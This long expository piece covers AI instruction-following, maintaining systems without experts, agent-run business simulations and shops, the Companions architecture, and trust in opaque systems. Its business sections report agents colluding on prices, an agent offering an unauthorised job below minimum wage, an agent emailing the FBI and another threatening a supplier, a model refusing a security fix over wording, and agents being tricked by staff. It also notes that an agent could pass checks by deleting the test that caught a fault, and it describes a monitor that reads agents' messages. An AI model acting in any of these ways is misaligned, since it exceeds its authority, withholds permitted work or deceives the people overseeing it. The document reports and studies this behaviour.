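Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that "all" includes the doctor, a lost appointment would take an hour to rebook, and answering a question takes the traveller a minute. Guessing would waste an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If it were equally unsure about a file's name, and a wrong name took two minutes to fix, guessing would waste an average of only 0.2 minutes, so it should go ahead.

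An agent can ask too many questions or too few. Kirk and colleagues' household agent asked about the goal for every object, and its three jobs involved 58 different objects. When it guessed instead, it was right for at least 77% of them, so most of the questions were unnecessary. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever asked in Liu and colleagues' simulated shop, even though the researchers had replaced the task description with a row of x's. Most real requests are clearer than that, so the result doesn't show how often the model would misread an ordinary one, though L is high in a shop.

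Developers can also tell a model how to treat instructions in general. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, set the aim of models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models were to follow a chain of command made up of the document itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This mainly settles whose instructions count when they conflict. It helps less when one person gives a single instruction that doesn't say quite what they meant.

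*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises OpenAI's guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. An instruction is usually the best evidence of what someone values, but it isn't conclusive, so the assistant should notice, for example, that a sick person probably wants to keep a doctor's appointment. OpenAI says it made this change because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

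The document sets out what OpenAI wants, and doesn't measure how often its models achieve it. Its approach can also fail, because a model allowed to look past the literal words can misjudge what the user meant. A user who really did want to cancel everything, because the doctor was coming to the house instead, would be annoyed to find the appointment still there. When the stakes are high and the evidence is mixed, asking the user is still safer than acting on either reading.

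Dogs rarely cause this kind of trouble, mostly because they can do so little on command. Following new combinations of commands and names, as Chaser did, is about the limit. A dog that has learnt to fetch the keys won't work out how to "get the house ready for visitors". Guide dogs refuse commands that would take their owner into traffic, but trainers have to teach them to do so. When a dog gets a command wrong, it usually does nothing or does something familiar at the wrong moment, and its owner has seen nearly everything it might do. An agent such as a Dot will attempt almost any request, so its user may not discover that it took "cancel all of Thursday's appointments" to include a doctor's appointment until the surgery confirms the cancellation.

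## Running for months without expert maintenance

An assistant that works for a year has to cope with changes during that time. The doctor's surgery may move to a new booking website, a note about early flights may go out of date, and the program may crash halfway through a payment. In most AI systems, specialists deal with these problems. They correct rules, retrain models, restart whatever has crashed and watch for *drift*, a distribution shift that builds up gradually. A system can take over this work only if it can tell that something has gone wrong.

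### XCON and its maintainers

XCON, originally called R1, was an expert system that checked orders for computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. XCON completed each order and worked out where the parts should go in the cabinet. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it and delivered it in 1980.

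In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit recalls that the company could not just keep running the system as Carnegie Mellon had designed it. Most of the engineers who had to maintain it were not AI experts, and none knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. DEC later gave new maintainers of expert systems a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

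Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new language.

Upkeep grows faster than the number of rules because each new rule has to fit with all the others. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in the first free slot and another reserves that slot for a power supply. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they produce a computer that nobody can assemble. With n rules, n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs might interact in this way:

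| Year | Rules in XCON | Pairs that might interact |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 750 | 280,875 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

The number of rules grew about eightfold and the number of rule pairs 68-fold. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. If 62 modules held 100 rules each, and rules affected only others in the same module, 306,900 pairs would remain. Real modules are never that separate, since a power supply, for example, has to serve the disk drives.

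Wright and colleagues built a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T. Its language automatically flagged contradictions in the stored knowledge, which made maintenance easier. But consistent rules can still be out of date. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, on a schedule the maintainers did not control, and somebody had to enter every change.

### Sutton's verification principle

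Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wrote several short notes about this problem in November 2001. In the note of 12 November, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI system that relies too much on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), written three days later, states the general principle that a system can acquire and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself.

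Many early chess programs, for example, had rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. As programmers added more, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant maintenance. Programs that searched ahead soon beat them, because a search can show that a move leads to a good position without anyone writing a rule for it. Even Deep Blue, the most famous search program, relied on people to tune the formula that scored positions, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own formula.

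In the note of 14 November, Sutton applied the idea to a program that recognises chairs. If the program learns only from labelled pictures, it depends on people to say what is a chair. If it instead controls a robot that can sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can pick out an object as a chair, have the robot try to sit on it, and use the result as a new training example. When the attempt fails, the program can detect and correct its mistake without a person labelling anything.

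Checking a fact is much more complicated than stating it. To check that the lunchroom is one floor below, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, going down them, opening doors and getting past people, and a separate test of whether it has arrived. Sutton complained that the robots of the time had the routines but not the tests. A robot could classify something as a doorway, fail to get through it, and classify the next one the same way.

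### What a system can check by acting

Sitting on something doesn't quite test whether it is a chair, since a low wall or a sturdy table would also pass, so Sutton wrote of recognising a "sittable thing". A robot that sets out chairs for guests still needs people to tell it which sittable things they would accept.

The test also misses rare faults. If a type of chair collapses under one sitter in a hundred, a single test will miss the problem 99% of the time. The robot would have to sit down about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a collapse.

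Other checks do damage, such as sending a customer an email to find out whether it will offend them. Acting on a contract is little use for checking whether it is legal, because an illegal one may cause no trouble for years. An agent also can't confirm by acting that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, one of Sutton's own examples of the facts people put in databases. It has to trust a source for that. Only the traveller can say whether "all of Thursday's appointments" was meant to include the doctor's appointment.

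The principle was too strong as a claim about how a system acquires knowledge, since language models have learnt a great deal about chairs from text without sitting on one. It holds up better as a claim about how a system maintains knowledge. A model's weights encode many facts that were true when it was trained, and nothing marks the ones that have since changed. An agent with a search engine can look up any of these facts, but it first needs a reason to doubt them.

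How much one programmer can understand is not an absolute limit on a program's size either. DEC got past that limit with modules and more staff, and many modern programs are far too big for any one person to understand. But programmers keep such programs working largely with automated tests, which run after each change and check whether the program still does what it should. This reliance on automated tests supports Sutton's main point, although people still write many of them.

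### The hidden costs of machine learning

The parts of a neural network interact, even though it has no hand-written rules that could conflict. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A network learns from all its inputs together, so adding or removing one can alter how much it relies on the rest. *Technical debt* is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

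In one of their examples, a company replaces its old product numbers with new ones but leaves both in the data. The network continues to use the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them. The network may keep producing predictions, but worse ones, and nobody gets an error message.

Sculley and colleagues also pointed out that the learning program is only a small part of a working system. Most of the code collects data, converts it from one format to another, and delivers the results. As one check, they recommended comparing how often the system predicts each outcome with how often it happens. If a shop's system predicts that customers will return 5% of orders and they return 9%, something has changed. An operator can run this check without looking inside the system, but usually has to look inside to find the cause.

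With language models, the work is divided differently. The company that trains the model maintains its weights, while the businesses that use it maintain the instructions, tools, stored data and tests around it. When a business switches to a newer model, it has to test all of these again.

### Simulated businesses

Much of the evidence on long unattended runs comes from asking agents to run a business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each of these tasks is easy, but the agent had to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages.

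The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But in its worst run the model sold nothing and finished with $476. On average, it stopped making sales about four fifths of the way through a run.

Most failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. They often came later in the day, so its attempt to restock failed. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, found that its account was still being charged the daily fee, and emailed the FBI to report a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats over goods that had arrived, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a long breakdown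 when it reread an old email, noticed the date and restocked the machine.

Those models are well out of date, and newer ones last much longer. The successor test, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to slides published by AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for typical coding tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The balances alone would not have shown an owner that the models had also begun coordinating their prices by email, or that GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

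Agents still struggle to run more complicated businesses. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Customers' preferences drifted, competitors improved, and the agent had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended above $1 million in their best runs, but many other runs ended in bankruptcy. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, became more passive once it had cash in reserve, and lost every customer midway through the simulation. Claude Fable 5 had fewer customers but retained them, and it kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run.

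None of these models matched a simple program that followed fixed rules. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found much the same with 20 simulated vending machines that shared a warehouse for 180 days. Four of the five models did worse than a rule-based program for managing stock. The five included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but not their makers' strongest models. The people who wrote the rules presumably also knew how the simulated world worked, while DEC's staff had no such knowledge of the next year's products.

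Simulations leave out most of what maintainers do. A run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time, but over a real year, suppliers redesign their websites, passwords expire and companies retire models. The simulations test whether an agent can stay on task, but not whether the software around it will keep working.

### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which had made too many mistakes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the business expanded to New York and London and weeks with a loss became rare.

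Much of the improvement came from engineers. They moved Claudius to newer models, rewrote its instructions and gave it better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. This was expert maintenance, even though nobody edited any weights.

People also stepped in while the shop was running:

- Claudius had to check with a person before making any purchase.
- It was ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.
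- It offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.
- An employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive of the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

Anthropic gives no overall rate of interventions, but the rule about purchases was enough to make them routine. The employees also tried to trick Claudius, as did the Wall Street Journal reporters who later tested the system. Futurism reports that the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

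Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit, and in September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as losing money fast.

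Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna only issued warnings and arranged extra training, until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The café opened in mid-April 2026 and soon made more than $5,700 in sales, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), but less than $5,000 of its original budget was left. New cafés often lose money at first, so the egg order is better evidence about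 the agent than the café's finances. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but the human staff who do the physical work evidently also catch mistakes.

### Memory, errors and checks

Luna's policy was still in its memory, but Luna didn't retrieve it. Similarly, in Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never read one. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson let it see more recent text. The models' failures also didn't coincide with their contexts filling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days later.

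An agent's errors can also feed on themselves. Once it has written that the business is closed, that statement is part of the context for its next decision. How much this matters depends on how easily it recovers. Let a be the chance that a working agent goes off course on a given day, and b the chance that one already off course recovers on a given day. Over a long run:

share of days on course = b / (a + b)

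Suppose an agent goes off course on 2% of days. If it has a 50% chance of recovering each day, it spends about 96% of its time on course. With a 0.5% chance, it spends only 20% of its time on course, and halving the rate of new errors would raise that only to 33%. An agent that seldom recovers therefore gains much more from better checks than from slightly fewer mistakes.

A check works best when it gives the agent information it didn't already have. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers worked much better, because a look-up can contradict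 what the agent assumed.

Outside monitoring has the same difficulty. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an automatic monitor that reads the agents' messages in overlapping stretches. The monitor often lacks the context to judge whether an agent is telling the truth, so the company also occasionally uses a reasoning model to review longer records.

### Agents that repair software

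Software suits self-maintenance better than shopkeeping does, because an agent can run the code it has just changed. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, tested 12 models on programming tasks, including bug fixes. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 58 of 63 runs. A failed repair does little harm if a test catches it and the agent can restore the previous version.

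Results vary widely by task. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra fully solved an average of 28% of 30 tasks in September. On average, its attempts came 82% of the way to a complete solution, but a partly repaired app may still not open. In the Rails tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of how the bug report was worded. If an agent had to maintain itself, such a refusal would leave the fault in place until a person noticed it.

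These tests also give the agent a description of the job and a way to score the result, whereas an agent that maintains itself has to notice the fault first. Some faults are obvious. If the surgery's new website makes the booking tool return an error, a leading agent could probably rewrite the tool and test it. But there was no error when Luna stopped applying its attendance policy.

The business simulations offer some evidence on the harder cases. In CEO-BENCH, the strongest agents wrote their own programs to forecast cancellations and cash, so they can build tools that nobody supplied. In AutoVend, agents struggled to use what they learnt from sales to run the machines better, even though they could query detailed records and keep a notebook. In the real shops, people at Anthropic and Andon Labs handled the engineering. No agent in these runs was responsible for its own software for months,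 so the evidence that agents could manage it comes from much shorter repairs.

Even an agent that programs very well would need some limits when maintaining its own code. If it can edit its own tests, it can hide a fault by deleting the test that found it. An agent left alone for months therefore needs at least one check that it can't change, and a way to restore the last version that passed that check.

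## Companions: one design for all three properties

Since the mid-2000s, Forbus's group at Northwestern has been building Companions, a cognitive architecture meant to be robust, trainable and taskable, and to keep running without its builders. It stores most of its knowledge as separate logical statements rather than as neural network weights. The group uses it to study how to make software that works as an apprentice. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn much of what they know from others in their culture.

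### The seven design goals

Forbus and colleagues set out seven goals in 2008. They didn't sort them by property, so the last column is an interpretation:

| Design goal | In practice | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy at the centre | The Companion reasons and learns by comparing situations | Trainable |
| Extensive conceptual knowledge | It starts with a large store of everyday facts | Robust |
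| Flexible reasoning | It combines analogy with logic, planning and outside programs, under time limits | Robust |
| Parallel operation | Several programs work on different jobs at once | Robust |
| Learning all the time | It sets itself learning goals and pursues them in the background | Trainable |
| Extended lifetime | It keeps running between sessions and remembers earlier ones | Running without experts |
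| Natural interaction | People teach and direct it with language and sketches | Trainable and taskable |

Only some of these goals reflect claims about how minds work. The group believes that analogy is central to human thought, but it chose its logic and planning software largely for convenience.

A Companion contains several programs, which the group calls agents. One agent tracks what the Companion is working on and keeps retrieving similar past cases. Another, the Executive, sets priorities and stops an attempt at learning that isn't making progress.

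### Learning by analogy

Companions follow the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of *structure-mapping*. According to this theory, people compare two situations by matching the relations within them, such as one thing fitting into another or one event causing another.

Forbus and colleagues give the example of someone who has learnt that a key starts one car and assumes a key will start the next. Suppose a Companion has stored three past cases: starting an old car with a key, opening a bicycle lock with a key, and starting a lawnmower by pulling a cord. It has to start an unfamiliar hire car. Its description of the car includes an engine, a slot and a key that fits the slot.

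**Retrieving a similar case.** The Companion makes a rough comparison with every stored case. In simplified form, it counts how often each kind of object and relation occurs in each description:

rough score = sum over all kinds of (count in the new case × count in the stored case)

| Kind of object or relation | Hire car | Old car | Bicycle lock | Lawnmower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
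| Engine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is part of | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rough score** | | **9** | **5** | **5** |

This score ignores which object fits into which, so it can be calculated quickly for a large library. The Companion then compares the best-scoring case in detail, along with up to two others if their scores are close enough.

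**Aligning the two cases.** The detailed comparison pairs the old key with the new key and the old slot with the new slot, because in each car the key fits the slot. It also pairs the two engines. It favours pairings that preserve whole systems of relations, especially causes and effects, so a difference in the cars' colour matters little.

**Inferring missing facts.** The Companion has a stored fact that turning the key made the old car's engine run. It has no such fact about the hire car, so it infers that turning the new key will make the new engine run. This is only a conjecture, which it can check against other knowledge or by trying it. If the hire car has a start button, the conjecture is wrong.

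**Merging similar cases.** If two cases are similar enough, the Companion merges them into a general description and gives each fact a probability, the share of merged cases in which it was true. After it merges a red car and a blue car that both start with a key, "turning the key starts the engine" has a probability of 1 and "the car is red" has a probability of 0.5. If it then adds eight more cars, three of them with start buttons, the probability that turning the key starts the engine falls to 0.7. A case that isn't similar enough to any other stays separate.

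A Companion can therefore use a lesson after a single example and generalise later. Storing a new case also leaves the old ones unchanged, which avoids the catastrophic forgetting that affects neural networks. But a new case can still hurt performance if the Companion retrieves it when an older one would have been more useful.

A later version also learns from near misses, examples that closely resemble a concept but belong to a different one. Forbus and Hinrichs report that this raised a Companion's accuracy at recognising geographical features such as bays and isthmuses in a strategy game from 62% to 77%.

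### What Companions have learnt

The Educational Testing Service, which administers the Advanced Placement physics exam in American high schools, tested whether a Companion could apply worked solutions to new problems. The Companion could do basic algebra but started with no physics equations. After each exam it received solutions about as detailed as a textbook's, and it had to find every equation by analogy with them. Some new problems differed from earlier ones only in their numbers, while others combined parts of several earlier problems.

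Access to the earlier solutions improved the Companion's initial performance by an average of 63.8%. Forbus and colleagues traced most of the failures to errors in how the problems were represented and to some physics-specific strategies. When they fixed these and repeated the experiment, the average improvement was 98.5%. The analogies seem to have worked well, but experts had to find and fix the other faults.

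A textbook is harder to learn from because the text and the diagrams each leave things out. In *Multimodal Knowledge Capture from Text and Diagrams*, Lockwood and Forbus used a chapter on levers from a US Navy training manual, with eight pages of text and 15 diagrams. They rewrote the text in simplified English, cut sentences such as "Machines are your friends", and redrew the diagrams in a sketching program that works out which parts touch or lie above others. The system then aligned the text with the sketches by the same method used for the two cars. For example, if the text called the fulcrum F, the system paired the word "fulcrum" with the part labelled F in the sketch.

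The system answered 12 of 15 homework questions correctly. The manual had 29 questions on levers, but the researchers left out 14 that required solving equations and translated the rest into logic by hand.

One of the three failures shows how the method can be brittle. The system was asked to find a third-class lever, in which the effort is applied between the fulcrum and the load, but it chose a first-class lever, in which the fulcrum is in the middle. The correct lever was drawn upside down compared with the one in the chapter. The wrong lever had its fulcrum underneath, as in the chapter, and the system gave this and other shared positions more weight than the order of the parts. The other two failures came from questions that required adding two lengths, but the system expected to find a single labelled length.

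The reading was only semi-automatic, because a person chose the meaning when the language program couldn't settle it. *Towards Interpretation Strategies for Multimodal Instructional Analogies*, by Chang and Forbus, describes how to automate this step for lessons that teach by analogy. One lesson compares a cell to a city and a mitochondrion to a power station. "Cell" could also mean a battery cell or a prison cell, but the accompanying sketch has a part labelled as an animal cell, so the Companion prefers the biological meaning. From the comparison it can infer that mitochondria provide energy.

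Forbus and Hinrichs report that after a set of such lessons, a Companion answered 11 of 14 questions on the same topics from the New York Regents exam. With so few questions, the true success rate both here and in the experiment on levers could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. In both experiments, people had written the lessons in English simple enough for the system to process.

In *Combining Analogy with Language Models for Knowledge Extraction*, Ribeiro and Forbus (2021) used text from Simple English Wikipedia, which is written in simple English but had not been rewritten for the system. The Companion paired facts it already had with sentences that mentioned the same things, and learnt which sentence patterns express which kinds of fact. For example, it learnt a pattern from a sentence about bees having a stinger, then used it to extract the fact that antlers are a body part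 of male deer from "Male deer have antlers".

The Companion extracted 976 commonsense facts from 2,679 articles, and an estimated 71.4% of them were correct. It used BERT, an early language model, to choose between meanings of ambiguous words and to filter out implausible facts. Without the filter, only 45.7% of the facts were correct. When the researchers instead trained BERT to extract facts without analogy, 20.8% were correct.

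The combination worked better than either method alone, but about 280 of the 976 facts were probably still wrong. A system that added them all to its permanent knowledge would have to find those errors later.

### Keeping a Companion running

A Companion's working memory can fill up with facts it no longer needs until one of its agents crashes. By 2008 the agents could check how much memory they had left and how many inferences and comparisons they were storing, and they could clear their working memory. The group had also written the basic operations for replacing a failing agent while the Companion was running. But it had no good theory of when to clear an agent's memory or replace the agent. An agent has to clear its memory before it crashes, but it loses useful work if it does so too early.

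For years researchers had little chance to find out. In 2017 Forbus and Hinrichs acknowledged that most cognitive architectures, including their own, ran only during experiments.

SocialBot was one of the first Companions to run and accumulate knowledge over a longer period, in sessions that can last several weeks. On Microsoft Teams, it answers questions about courses, staff and events in Northwestern's computer science department. Users can also tell it which food, drink and research topics they like, so it can recommend events.

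SocialBot reads the department's website every night, which creates a problem when a page changes. Suppose Monday's events page lists a talk by Dr Lee in room 10, and Tuesday's lists the same talk in room 20. If SocialBot only adds what it reads, it will have two rooms for one talk. If it deletes everything it learnt from Monday's page, it may lose facts that other pages support.

Nakos and Forbus solved this with *provenance records*, which store where each fact came from and when. When the Companion reads a new version of a page, it withdraws the old version's record and deletes only the facts that no remaining record supports:

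| Fact | Records on Monday | Records on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Lee is giving a talk | Monday's events page | Tuesday's events page | Kept |
| The talk is in room 10 | Monday's events page | None | Deleted |
| The talk is in room 20 | None | Tuesday's events page | Added |
| Dr Lee works in the department | Monday's events page, staff page | Staff page | Kept |

Conversations differ from web pages because what a user says today doesn't normally cancel what they said last week, so the Companion keeps the record of each conversation. It can also store a chain of sources for a fact, such as a file that reports what a user said, and reconsider the fact if it withdraws any source in the chain.

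Provenance records let a system remove facts that a source has dropped, but they don't show whether the source was right. If the department forgot to update its page, SocialBot would still send people to room 10. Sutton's verification principle would require SocialBot to have a way to find out that the room was empty.

SocialBot also has to share what it learns among its agents. It talks to several users at once through separate agents, each with its own copy of the knowledge base. If a user tells one agent that they have stopped drinking coffee, another agent might offer them coffee the next day. An agent called the Archivist prevents this by keeping the master copy of everything learnt during a session. The other agents send it their changes and fetch updates at the start and end of each conversation. The Archivist also saves the new knowledge to a permanent store so that developers can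 include it in later versions.

### What people still do by hand

Nakos and Forbus call their goal *knowledge autonomy*, meaning that a Companion can acquire and maintain its knowledge by itself. They describe the provenance records and the Archivist as early steps. As of 2025, much of the work still fell to people:

- Every source of the shared knowledge base, which holds over 700,000 facts, required some checking or editing by hand.
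- Developers decided what went into the shared knowledge base, and fixed a wrong fact by finding the file that contained it and editing it.
- The group had no settled rules for where a Companion should store what it learnt, or for how new facts should interact with old ones that might themselves be wrong.
- A Companion had no general way to judge how far to trust a source or how long a fact would stay true. "Male deer have antlers" lasts indefinitely, while "the location of the talk is TBA" may last a day.

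The group had also not tested at scale whether a Companion could choose what to learn next. SocialBot handles every step from taking in information to storing it permanently, but mostly for simple facts such as which foods a user likes.

Nakos and Forbus recommend "closing the loop". When a job keeps causing trouble for developers, the system probably lacks an ability that would let it do the job itself. Provenance records, for example, made it easier for developers to update files without deleting the wrong facts, and they now let SocialBot replace an old events listing without help.

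### Companions against language models

The group's main argument for analogy is that it needs much less data. Forbus and Hinrichs point out that a machine learning system starting each task from scratch has to learn many separate things at once, such as what the objects are and how they behave. A Companion starts with general knowledge and can reuse what it learns in later tasks. In some experiments, analogy-based methods matched the best results of the time with several orders of magnitude fewer examples.

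That comparison leaves out the work of building a Companion's starting knowledge, much of which came from Cyc's hand-written facts. The comparison also matters less when the alternative is a language model, which doesn't learn each task from scratch either. A Companion's advantage is now clearer in retaining what it learns, since it can store a new case permanently without retraining.

A Companion would still need a very large number of examples. Forbus and Hinrichs cite a rough estimate that matching a reasonable fraction of a college graduate's knowledge would take at least 45 million examples, which the system would merge into at least 2 million generalised concepts. Even if each fact from the Wikipedia experiment counted as a whole example, a Companion would have to read about 120 million articles at the experiment's rate of facts per article. Conversations, games and better reading methods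 could speed up the learning, but nobody has shown that the method works at close to this scale.

Language models can handle a much wider range of text than Companions. A leading model can process ordinary English on almost any subject, whereas Companions have mostly learnt from text that people simplified for them. Nakos and Forbus (2023), in *Using Large Language Models in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, acknowledge that simplifying text this way doesn't scale and that rule-based language programs are brittle on natural text. New kinds of task can also require programming. For example, before Companions could learn to play games, the group had to write agents that connected them to the game programs.

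One possible remedy is to have a language model simplify the text first. When the group tried this on a summary of a legal case, the result read well but left out that the police had a search warrant when they broke into a home. A Companion working from the simplified version could reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Current models would probably leave out such facts less often, but the Companion would still need a way to detect when they did.

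Correction is a strength of Companions, at least for their developers, who can find a wrong fact, see where it came from and delete it without disturbing the rest. This is much harder to do with a language model's weights. But it requires inspecting the system's internals and being able to read its logical statements. SocialBot's users can change their own preferences but can't yet correct most of its knowledge. A person using a language model can correct it in plain words about almost anything, though the correction may not last.

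A language model depends on a large company to retrain it, and Companions depend on a small research group to curate their knowledge and extend their abilities. The company's work serves millions of people at once, so an ordinary user is less likely to need an expert's help with a language model than with a Companion.

The group's methods for upkeep may be more widely useful than its architecture. If the traveller's assistant kept a source and date with each of its notes, it could replace its notes on the surgery's booking page whenever the page changed. It would have no reason to delete the rule about early flights, because that came from the traveller.

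## Trusting a system without looking inside it

The developers of a Companion inspect it to keep it running when they correct its stored facts, but people may also want to inspect a system to find out whether it is safe. The comparison with dogs obscures this difference because nobody reads a dog's brain for either purpose. A lift that repaired itself would need no mechanic, but its passengers would still want an inspector to check the cables. Similarly, an assistant that kept its own tools and notes up to date would need no expert to maintain it, but someone might still have to find out what it would do with a bank card in a new situation.

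Forbus's condition about experts concerns upkeep. Spohrer's *New teaching curriculum, discovery process, and political philosophy needed*, an undated opinion piece, rejects the aim of running without experts. Spohrer, who studies how people and machines work together, was replying to a colleague who wanted systems to learn for years "without humans who understand its internals in the loop".

Spohrer's reason concerns research methods, not safety. He thinks universities, companies and governments don't yet build such systems in an open or agile enough way, and that people and machines would improve faster by learning from each other. His example is Paul MacCready's work on human-powered flight. Other teams spent a year or more on a plane that crashed within minutes, so MacCready set out to design one that he could rebuild in hours. This is a good argument for having experts available while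 a system is being developed. It is a weaker argument about the finished product, since a plane's eventual owner would prefer not to rebuild it.

### Handlers instead of users

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) makes the fullest use of the comparison with dogs on safety. It deals with high-stakes fields such as medicine and, above all, war. Wood argues that professionals who work with opaque AI systems should think of themselves not as users but as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't explain how a dog's brain produces its behaviour, but has seen enough of that dog to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

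Wood takes a distinction between two kinds of trust from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. *Performance trust* is confidence that someone or something is capable and reliable, while *moral trust* is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. A targeting system that hits enemy vehicles every time but takes no account of nearby civilians may earn performance trust without deserving any moral trust. A system that strikes less reliably because it holds back near civilians may be more ethical, a difference that a single score for trustworthiness would hide.

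According to Wood, an opaque system could earn most of this trust through its behaviour. Tests in many conditions could show that it is capable and reliable, and if it always held back when a target was unclear, people could reasonably call it ethical. Sincerity is harder, because it isn't clear how a machine could be sincere. Wood also notes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

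That last example shows that familiarity produces trust, but not that the trust is justified. In a footnote, Wood concedes that owners aren't always better at predicting what their pets will do, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. The handlers whose expectations affected where detection dogs "found" drugs were certified professionals working with their own dogs.

Wood therefore asks handlers for much more than everyday familiarity with the system. They should be present during its training, learn what data it trains on, try to trick or break it, and help technicians look for faults after a mission. They don't need to understand the system's internals, but they aren't really non-experts either. An ordinary user of one of OpenAI's Dots has done none of this.

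The handler is also responsible for what the system does. If a combat dog bites the wrong person, its handler has to answer for it, because deciding when to take off the muzzle is the handler's job. Similarly, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with an AI system, but the handler would have to judge whether using it there was lawful, and call off the strike if it wasn't. Wood offers this as an answer to the "responsibility gap", the worry that a machine might do harm for which nobody is to blame. It gives the handler a strong reason to be careful, but blaming the handler may not always be fair, since there are some faults that only the system's makers could have found.

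Wood grants that the comparison fails in several ways. Networked AI systems can spread one mistake across many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, usually in a particular situation, while an AI system's mistake may come from bad training data and indicate a fault that affects the whole system. Soldiers also have to be willing to lose a machine, which is difficult if they have bonded with it. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

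### What trust in a dog rests on

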